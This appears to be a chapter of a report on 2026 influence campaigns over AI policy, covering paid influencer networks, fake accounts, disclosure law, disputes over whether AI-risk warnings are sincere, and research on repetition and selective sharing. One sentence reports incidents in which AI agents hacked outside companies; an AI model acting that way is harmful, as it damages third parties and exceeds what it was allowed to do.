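Several of the operations exposed in 2026 were mainly about computer chips. On 14 January President Trump formally approved the sale of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. The next day about a dozen conservative influencers, some with more than a million followers, began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act. This little-known House bill would let Congress review exports of advanced chips to hostile countries, much as it reviews arms sales.

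Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compares the posts. Seven accounts wrote that the bill would "strip" Trump of power, and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Eight mentioned winning or losing the AI race, but this is weak evidence of copying because the phrase is so common. Two accounts also made the same typo, writing "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. This is much stronger evidence, because people seldom make that mistake unless they are copying from the same text.

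Some of the claims were false. One post said that the bill had "a long list of degenerate Democrats" as sponsors, but Brian Mast, a Republican, introduced it, and all its co-sponsors were Republicans. Other posts suggested that the bill would help China get chips, when it would have given Congress a way to block sales. The claim that it took away the president's constitutional authority was a matter of opinion, though Model Republic points out that the law Mast modelled it on has been in force since 1976.

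David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied "Correct" to a post that contained some of these errors. He may have been agreeing only with its argument about presidential authority, but he was in a good position to know who had sponsored the bill.

There is no proof that anyone paid for the posts. Several of the accounts appeared to have taken part in earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a company that recruits young conservatives to promote films and political causes without disclosing the business relationship, as The Texas Tribune (2023) reported. Model Republic acknowledges that another organisation, or none, could have been behind the posts, and that people who share an ideology sometimes spread the same talking points without being paid. Laura Loomer, one of the influencers, has strongly denied taking money for her posts. Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts that Model Republic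 could reach did not answer its questions, but this means little because it asked on a Friday night and published the next day.

Mast accused Nvidia without waiting for proof, telling its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "you and your paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies, according to Daily Caller News Foundation. Nvidia had an obvious interest in defeating the bill, and Huang opposed it openly, but neither fact shows that the company hired anyone.

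### The Urban Legend network

The evidence in the next case was stronger because the influencers' links could be traced. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. The money appeared to come through Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing company. Philip Dowdell, who led the investigation, identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns over more than a year, each promoting a different web page. The latest ended on 10 November, six days before he published.

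Urban Legend pays its creators for results such as clicks or sign-ups, so it has to know which creator sent each reader. Dowdell worked out how the links did this:

1. The influencer posts a shortened link.
2. The link forwards the reader to a tracking address, with a code for the creator and the campaign.
3. The tracking address forwards the reader almost instantly to the promoted article.

Many of the final addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and none listed another source without it. The same tracking address had handled links from a creator who confirmed to WIRED, for an earlier investigation, having a contract with Urban Legend. An archived copy of the company's software from December 2023 included terms under which creators "will be paid fees for Conversions". One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links invited her followers to become paid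 influencers too and gave them a referral link to the company.

This is very good evidence that the campaigns ran through Urban Legend and reasonable evidence that the influencers earned money from them. It is much weaker evidence of who the clients were. One post was labelled an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to Sacks. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, for instance by defending chip sales to China or sharing an interview with Huang, but an ally or an investor could have paid for those.

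Some of the articles seem to have been paid for as well. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, published an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours. A reader could therefore have seen a paid post recommending a paid article, with neither payment disclosed in the post. Urban Legend declined to comment, and the websites did not respond.

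The campaigns promoted a mix of messages. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and out of step with the administration, and that the administration was right about China and chips. Most of the others opposed regulation or otherwise defended the industry, including by attacking "AI doomers", but three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or favoured safety measures. A single sponsor seems unlikely to have wanted all of these messages. OpenAI's president, for example, helps to fund the network behind Build American AI and would gain nothing from attacks on OpenAI. Urban Legend looks more like a service that many clients hire, and most of the 8,000 or more tracked posts that Dowdell found were not about AI.

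In *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, Udinmwen (2026) puts the campaigns' reach at 14 million followers. The number who read one of the articles was certainly far smaller, because many people follow several of the accounts and most followers do not see any given post. Udinmwen's headline also presents the payments as fact, though Dowdell had described them as "likely".

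### Fake accounts

Six days before the Urban Legend report, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a network of more than 400 accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit that seemed to belong to invented people. They posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist, among others. X listed about 80% of them as based in the United States, but it flagged nearly all of those locations as possibly inaccurate. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times about Nvidia and AI, mostly against limits on chip exports. They insulted members of Congress from both parties and replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former national security official who favours the limits.

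The accounts also attacked Anthropic's views on AI safety and dismissed calls to slow the industry down, so this network came closer to spreading doubt about AI risk than the January posts had. Johnston traced it to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business. The same accounts supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests they too worked for several clients. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source. As with the January posts, the company stood to benefit, but no evidence shows that it paid for the network.

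### What paid influencers must disclose

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, expects anyone paid to endorse a product to say so clearly. Its guidance covers the marketing of goods and services but not purely political messages, so American law has stricter disclosure rules for someone paid to praise a face cream than for someone paid to praise an AI policy.

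Election law covers part of the gap. The Federal Election Commission requires a notice of who paid on certain online advertisements, chiefly those that political committees buy and those that urge people to vote for or against a candidate. The requirement applies to messages that someone pays to place on another person's website or platform. When the commission updated its internet rules in 2022, it did not expressly extend them to influencers paid to post on their own accounts. A super PAC must still report its spending, but it can list a payment to a marketing agency without naming the creators the agency hires.

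A video about China and AI that mentions no candidate generally falls outside these election rules. Federal lobbying law doesn't cover such a video either, because it applies to people who contact officials, not to efforts to stir up the public. Even if somebody paid for the posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, the influencers may have had no federal duty to disclose it. The missing disclosures in these cases were misleading but not necessarily illegal.

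Texas went further in 2024, when its ethics commission began requiring people to disclose payment for political posts. It acted after influencers defended Ken Paxton, the state's impeached attorney general, in a campaign that Influenceable was thought to have organised. The commission's general counsel said that "at least one business" now made its money this way, according to Model Republic. But a state ethics rule like this is of little use against a campaign aimed at Congress.

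Many influencers seem willing to leave payments undisclosed. Shortly before the midterm elections, investigators for NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) posed as buyers and offered TikTok influencers money to promote candidates. Of the influencers tested, 35% agreed to do so without disclosing the payment.

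## The charge that warnings about AI are the campaign

Some people accused of misleading the public about AI risk answer that the real campaign is the one warning of catastrophe. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, says rich donors paid to make Americans afraid of the technology. AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute, two research organisations critical of the AI industry, blame the companies instead. They think talk of the end of the world benefits AI firms by drawing attention away from the harm AI already does.

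The four tests for a campaign of doubt also apply to people who warn about AI, but the last one has to change. They mostly want rules sooner, so the question is whether they gain from being believed rather than from delay.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He said the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good.

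In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) traces the effective altruism movement to a pledge that two Oxford philosophers launched in 2009. Signers give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The movement's early causes included malaria and the treatment of farm animals. Some members, known as longtermists, give priority to protecting future generations, and many of them regard AI as one of the main dangers.

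Sacks took his figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traces much of their money to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. By her account, Moskovitz's organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave by far the most.

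The $1 billion is Weiss-Blatt's estimate of what these donors have spent on efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. It excludes their giving to causes such as malaria, but it covers far more than publicity. Open Philanthropy has paid for technical safety research, some of it at AI companies, and reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A grant to a leading AI developer is hard to explain as an attempt to spread fear of AI. Sacks called the whole sum "propaganda money", but it includes laboratory research as well as advocacy, so it doesn't show how much the donors spent on persuading the public. Leading the Future, by comparison, started with more than $100 million, all of it for politics.

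Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had worked: 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same two figures, along with 40% for Canada, 36% for the Netherlands, and figures close to China's for Indonesia and Thailand. Americans therefore felt much as people in other rich countries did, and a campaign to reshape the American debate would not explain why the Dutch were slightly warier.

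Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised another objection to Roytburg. He said most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the donors talk about. This objection is weaker now, because by September 2026 many Americans also told pollsters they feared for humanity's survival. Adelstein also argued that a rich person's agreement with a warning is no argument against it, and that point still stands.

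Sacks has a stronger case on who gains. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Tallinn led that round, and Bankman-Fried's FTX later bought a stake. Donors who own part of an AI company might profit from rules that its competitors find harder to meet. They might also lose a great deal, because some of the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map want to stop the work that makes Anthropic valuable.

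The charge fails the first two tests. The claim that AI might cause a catastrophe is disputed rather than false, and Sacks points to the donors' wealth and connections but gives no sign that they doubt what they pay others to say. His own claim about manufactured distrust does worse on the first test, because it rests on a misdescribed total and a selective comparison. He also has an interest in the matter, since he is a venture capitalist who has long argued for leaving AI companies largely unregulated.

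### Journalism fellows and a MAGA group

Disclosure is the weakest point for the people who warn about AI. Briceno (2026), in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, reports that The Verge, TIME and other outlets employed fellows to cover AI without telling readers who funded them. The money came from a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor, which readers of an article about Anthropic or OpenAI would want to know. This does not establish that the funding changed what the fellows wrote. Someone could study that by comparing their articles with those of colleagues on the same beat.

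Safety groups also pay for online content. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risk, runs a public grant programme for creators who make videos and other material about AI. This is more transparent than an agency's private offer to a lifestyle influencer, but viewers benefit only if the creator names the funder in the video.

Another dispute concerns Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards among Trump's supporters. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, and that some Trump allies wonder whether it is astroturf.

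The suspicion is reasonable. A movement whose members mostly lean left has an obvious motive to find conservative messengers, and Public First had already hidden its money behind a Latino group in Colorado. But Bannon and the letter's other signatories are real people. If effective altruists helped start the group and kept quiet about it, they misled people about its origins, but the support for the letter could still be genuine.

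### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI pursued a similar suspicion through the courts in 2025. While Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, including Encode AI and The Midas Project.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him a subpoena from OpenAI at his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said OpenAI was demanding his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The subpoena also asked for documents about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode AI had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the company wanted to know who funded the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Calvin answered that Encode AI had not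 received funding from Musk or communicated with him.

Kwon's reason is partly fair. Musk runs a competing AI company, and a defendant may reasonably ask whether a rival is paying for the briefs against it. That explains questions about Musk, but not a demand for documents about a state safety bill, which had little to do with his lawsuit. Even if OpenAI had only wanted information, a small organisation has to spend time and money on lawyers to respond to a subpoena, and that could discourage other critics.

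### The campaign of September 2026

Officials took up Sacks's charge after a burst of warnings from inside the industry. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said Coxon was right (Gil, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Warnings That AI Could Cause Human Extinction*). Trump, who was more worried about losing to China, said "No, I don't have any" when reporters asked whether he shared such concerns.

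Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. Musk and Sam Altman agreed with him, though Altman added that slowing did not mean stopping. Sacks told the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the warnings were a bid for "regulatory capture" or a "psyop" timed for the election. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the exchange.

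On 14 September Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he grouped fear of AI with climate change and the investigation of his ties to Russia, all of which he calls hoaxes. The same day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

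The Defense Department joined in, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes the effort as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

A week later, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Scoop*. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", that it put "shrimp over families", and that Amodei had helped to build its network. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly tie any of them to Amodei.

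Some of this has a basis. Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to effective altruism, and the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety. She says she does not identify with the term, and her brother Dario says he is not a member of the movement. Anthropic has an evident interest in distancing itself from the movement, which has become a political liability. But the memo's list of unpopular causes gives no reason to think that AI is safe, and someone who opposes one of those causes, such as veganism, can be just as worried about engineered diseases as someone who supports it.

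The claim that AI risk is a hoax is easier to test than the risk itself, because a hoax requires people who know that what they say is untrue. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Coxon left about two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which suggests that he believed what he was saying. A hoax would also have to involve Musk, Altman and Bannon, who have little else in common. Trump himself asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. The simplest answer is that they are worried, though a company might also want rules that hurt its rivals more.

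Trump had some reason to know better, since his administration had restricted or delayed some advanced models on national-security grounds. He could reply that his officials acted against hacking and other misuse, and that he was denying only that machines would take over. But he did not keep to that distinction in his posts, where he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

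On the other hand, the campaign hid very little. The president and the Pentagon posted under their own names, so readers could take the source into account, which readers of the Urban Legend posts could not do. Forlini says the campaign aimed to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turned into legislation, and the administration openly opposed such laws. The campaign doesn't seem to have persuaded most voters. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers".

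### Was Coxon's resignation staged?

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, made the most detailed case against Coxon. He argues that Coxon was already a committed believer when he joined the labs and deliberately timed his departure, whereas news reports had presented him as a programmer who grew alarmed by his work.

His evidence comes from before Coxon worked on large language models:

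- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he received a scholarship of $20,159 from Moskovitz's foundation, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies donors.
- The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy funds, has advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

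Goertzel acknowledges that the exact scholarship figure is "online gossip at this point", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He also grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt and that his technical record is real.

If the account is accurate and Coxon was already alarmed about AI when he joined Anthropic, his alarm is weaker evidence of what goes on inside the company. The account does not show that anyone directed him. Goertzel writes of a "well orchestrated" media strategy, but someone who had received a scholarship four years earlier and general careers advice could still have acted alone. The account also has no bearing on Hubinger, who stayed at the company and endorsed the warning.

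### The charge that catastrophe is a distraction

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the opposite charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch. He recalls the cigarette makers' meeting at the Plaza Hotel and the decades of calls for more research that followed. He argues that AI companies have done something radically different by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. In his view, this makes present dangers look small and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them.

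His main example is the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Musk and some other executives signed it, and Kayser-Bril points out that none of them paused. Musk founded xAI that year. At the time, European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, whose strictest rules dealt with harms such as discrimination. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the voluntary rules American companies had agreed to.

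These events fit the theory, but most of them also fit other explanations. Many signatories of the pause letter, including Bengio, a university professor, had no product to protect. The Commission did propose weakening the Act, but not until November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and it cited simplification and competitiveness as its reasons. Kayser-Bril also writes that American government documents from years such as 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But the White House's October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the possibility that superintelligent machines could drive humans extinct, though it concluded that the idea should have little influence on policy at the time.

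He thinks executives are more likely to have noticed how well the story worked than to have agreed on it in secret, and he does not claim to have found a plan. He is also wrong to treat AI as an exception to the tobacco industry's methods, since investors such as Martin Casado have asked for more evidence before regulation, as the cigarette makers did.

The theory has better support in Brussels, where Google and Microsoft asked for large-scale discrimination to become an optional item in the code of practice, and it did. The postponements of 2026 also mainly delayed protections against present harms. In both cases, the rules on catastrophic risk were weakened or delayed less than the rules on discrimination. Kayser-Bril would expect this, although the postponements were at least partly due to late technical standards.

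### Selling AI by warning about it

The AI Now Institute focuses more on effects than on motives. It argues that predictions of AGI sustain investment and give governments an excuse to neglect what current systems do. It says warnings about extinction often have the same effects, because they also present AI as immensely powerful. In its view, these warnings also encourage talk of an arms race with China and reduce the policy debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

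OpenAI is the best example in support of the charge. When the company started in 2015, its founders wrote that human-level AI could bring enormous benefits or do enormous damage. Concern about the dangers of AI has helped create some of the companies now racing to build it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with safety as its stated purpose, is another example.

The institute also argues that AI's power is exaggerated, citing a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Later evidence has weakened this argument. By September 2026 Anthropic said that AI was leading more than a quarter of its research and development, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Curi and Caputo mention a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. A firm can still exaggerate what its models do, but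 critics can no longer dismiss the warnings by saying that the technology is weak.

A security expert quoted in *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) calls Anthropic's warnings about its own models "pure hype". On this view, the warnings help Anthropic present itself as the responsible company, the only one people can trust. They probably do help its image, and a company that sells trust benefits when people think AI is dangerous. But such warnings can also keep a product from customers. The US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and lifted them after the company added safeguards.

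### Companies that deny the danger

Many of the largest AI firms play down talk of catastrophe, which would be odd if the industry were using it as a distraction. Huang, whose company earns more from AI than almost any other, campaigns for a more optimistic message, and so does Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Andreessen Horowitz has fought AI rules while mocking "existential angst". The distraction theory can apply only to the companies that warn of catastrophe, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, and to Musk.

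Those companies have a mixed record on binding rules. Altman asked Congress to license the most powerful systems, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk. A company that wanted rules on catastrophic risk instead of rules on present harms should have welcomed that bill. Anthropic asked for the bill to be weakened and then supported it.

Proponents of the distraction theory can answer that the companies wanted people to talk about AI risk but did not want the law. That may be true, in which case OpenAI's warnings were insincere. But this answer makes the theory hard to refute, because critics can call a company's warnings regulatory capture if it supports a rule and a distraction if it opposes one. Evidence of what the company believed in private would settle the matter, as it did for tobacco, but neither Kayser-Bril nor the AI Now Institute provides any.

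### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Even a sincere warning could distract from present harms, as AlgorithmWatch fears. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. Talk of existential risk would have to cause some effect, such as more investment in AI or more prominence for technology executives, and that effect would then have to draw attention from present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation certainly could distract from those harms, but it doubts that existential risk gives them their platform. It also notes that companies talk a good deal about immediate harms, which threaten their brands.

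The best evidence about the public comes from the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi described earlier, which suggest that people can hold both worries at once. However, participants read only five headlines, while AlgorithmWatch is describing years of news coverage.

Institutions have less room than people to attend to several AI risks at once. A parliamentary committee that spends its autumn on superintelligence has fewer hearings left for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms. Researchers could test this by tracking committee time, grants and staff over several years. The American state laws passed in 2025 are somewhat reassuring, since they dealt far more often with deepfakes than with catastrophic risk.

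Sacks and Kayser-Bril want opposite policies, but they judge sincerity by the same standard: people who truly feared their own product would stop making it. That standard is too strict, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, which is why Amodei wants every leading developer to slow down. But it is fair to ask a company that issues warnings to give something up, as Coxon gave up his shares. A developer could accept outside inspectors, hold back a profitable model or support a law that binds it, and people could then give its warnings more weight than they give an essay.

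## How repetition, false balance and flooding affect belief

People can come to believe something false without ever hearing a good argument for it. They may have heard the claim several times, seen only the evidence for one side, watched a lopsided question presented as an even debate, or been distracted from the subject by a flood of other messages. The research described here draws on trivia questions, climate change, Chinese social media and computer simulations. It suggests how a campaign about AI risk could work, whether the campaign warns people or reassures them, but it does not measure what any such campaign achieved.

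### Repetition

Psychologists usually test the illusory truth effect in two stages. People first read a list of statements, such as one about how long giraffes are pregnant, often while rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes the old statements with new ones. On average, they rate the old ones as truer. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth, which works well enough when most of what they hear is true.

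In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised ratings of its truth by 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The estimate is corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The correction was needed because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant result, which suggests that many studies without one went unpublished.

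The effect was 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia but only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read headlines more warily. For opinion-based claims it was 0.47, though that figure is based on only 12 results. A campaign about AI puts out both headlines and opinions, so it is hard to guess how large the effect of repetition would be.

The first exposure to a statement increases belief in it more than any later exposure. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed 57 people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later to rate each one's truth from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, compared with 4.26 for statements seen once, 4.78 for those seen nine times, and 4.87 for those seen 27 times. One exposure produced half of the total gain, and nine produced more than 90% of it. If political messages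 work the same way, a campaign gains more by reaching new people than by showing the same people a tenth advertisement.

Heavy repetition can also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which people read a newspaper interview that stated up to seven times that small loans had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect that the interview was meant to persuade them. A sponsor can avoid that suspicion by spreading a message through many people who seem independent, as Build American AI did with its lifestyle influencers.

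The effect of repetition also fades with time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people at up to four points in time. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones immediately after the first reading, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline across studies, but Henderson and colleagues' test is better because it followed the same people with the same method. A single advertisement probably does little for a claim's credibility several months later.

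People might rate a repeated sentence as slightly truer because it is familiar, without coming to believe it. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, tested this by checking whether people drew conclusions from falsehoods they had only seen in a true-or-false quiz. One falsehood was that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion of 1986. People who had read a falsehood were somewhat less likely to accept a true statement that contradicted it, such as that the shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003. Familiarity cannot explain this, because the true statement was new to them. The effect was about a third as large as when the researchers presented the falsehoods as facts in the first experiment, and larger in the second.

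### Do knowledge and warnings protect people?

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, a 2015 paper by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, concludes that repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the facts. In one example, quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, reading that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots made the statement seem truer even to people who could name the kilt when asked.

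Later work suggests that knowledge offers more protection against repetition. In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition increased belief in the true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in the plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and in the obvious ones by 0.17. The results fitted a model in which people first consult what they know and fall back on familiarity when that fails. Few voters know what a state bill on AI says, so most would have to judge claims about it by familiarity alone.

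Repetition can make a claim seem truer even to people whose views oppose it. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, showed Americans claims about the climate and asked them 15 minutes later to rate the truth of claims on a six-point scale. Among the 110 people in the second experiment who accepted climate science, one earlier exposure raised the average rating of sceptical claims from 3.18 to 3.78, past the midpoint of 3.5. Among those most alarmed about climate change, the average rose from 2.97 to 3.50. Both groups still rated the scientists' claims as truer overall, and repetition raised the ratings of those claims too.

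Of these experiments, this one is closest to the dispute over AI, because it used a contested subject on which people already had views. It suggests that repeated reassurance could affect even someone who worries about AI. The sample included too few climate sceptics to test the reverse, so it is weaker evidence on whether repeated warnings would move someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, warning people beforehand that some statements might be false made no reliable difference to the effect of repetition (0.34 with a warning, 0.44 without). Asking people to judge each statement's truth when they first read it cut the effect to 0.10. But the British Psychological Society reports experiments in which this helped only people who already knew the answer. Judging a claim about an obscure president did not protect people from the effect later,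 and a claim about a clause in an AI bill is likely to be just as obscure to most readers.

### Selective sharing

Someone can also mislead people with accurate studies, by choosing which ones they see. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer simulation of this strategy, which the tobacco companies used alongside selective funding. It works as follows:

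1. Scientists compare an old treatment, which succeeds half the time, with a new one. The new one is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. Those who favour it try it a fixed number of times per round. The others use the old one and learn nothing new.
3. The scientists share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief.
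4. Policymakers, who start out sceptical of the new treatment, run no trials. They hear from some of the scientists and update in the same way.
5. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.
6. The rounds continue until the scientists agree.

In many runs the scientists became almost certain that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. Nobody had faked a result, and the policymakers had applied Bayes' rule correctly to everything they received.

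Suppose, for example, that the new treatment actually succeeds 60% of the time, and the rival hypothesis is that it succeeds 40% of the time. Each study tries it on ten patients. By chance, about 17% of honest studies will record four successes or fewer. The propagandist finds three studies with exactly four successes each and sends them to a reader who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely.

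A study with four successes in ten is more likely if the true rate is 40%. To see by how much, divide its probability under the truth by its probability under the rival hypothesis:

(0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶) ÷ (0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶) = (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 4/9

Each study therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 4/9.

| Studies received | Odds for the truth | Belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
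| One | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two | 16 to 81 | 16% |
| Three | 64 to 729 | 8% |

The reader mistakenly treated the three studies as if nobody had picked them. Suppose the reader learned that scientists had run 20 such studies and that the propagandist had shared every one with fewer than five successes. If the treatment worked only 40% of the time, about 13 of the 20 should have had fewer than five successes. Only three did, so the reader should now be more than 99.9% sure that the treatment works. The same three studies support opposite conclusions depending on whether the reader knows how many others there were.

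Larger studies give a propagandist far fewer unfavourable results to select. With 100 patients in each, under 2% of honest studies would show success in fewer than half of patients. The propagandist could expect to find three unfavourable studies among about 18 small ones, but would need nearly 180 large ones to find as many.

A typical ten-patient study records six successes, which multiplies the odds by 9/4 and exactly cancels one of the propagandist's studies. Weatherall and colleagues accordingly found that policymakers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better, and when each study was larger. But if policymakers kept listening to the same few scientists, adding more scientists to the field often made things worse, because it gave the propagandist more studies to choose from.

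They also simulated a propagandist who runs studies and publishes only the favourable ones. This worked best when the propagandist split the work into the smallest possible studies, in the extreme case 1,000 studies of one trial each, and reported only the failures. When many scientists were working on a hard problem, passing on other people's results was often more effective, as well as cheaper and harder to detect.

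The simulation shows that selective sharing can work, but it doesn't measure how often it has. A real official might be suspicious that the propagandist's results are all unfavorable, but the simulated policymakers don't account for this. They can also count a study twice, once when a scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist lost some influence but the pattern remained.

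For AI, the model fits questions that researchers can test repeatedly, such as whether a chatbot helps novices plan a biological attack. A developer that ran 20 small trials could publish only the three that found no danger, and an opponent could publicise only the three most frightening. The model does not fit the risk of extinction, because nobody can run trials of it. Experts can make forecasts, but even a full set of those would not settle the question as a full set of trials could.

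### False balance

*A dangerous balancing act* describes false balance as a bias that usually comes from trying to avoid bias. A reporter who quotes one expert from each side, for example, may be trying to be fair.

The clearest example is climate change. About 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but in recent surveys the public's estimate was between 57% and 67%, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. The paper attributes part of the gap to prominent dissenters who seem to have relevant expertise but rarely do. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which disputed the consensus, had 105 signatories, but many worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied having signed it. Texts that feature such people lower readers' estimates of how much scientists agree, and those estimates influence what people think about climate change and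 its solutions.

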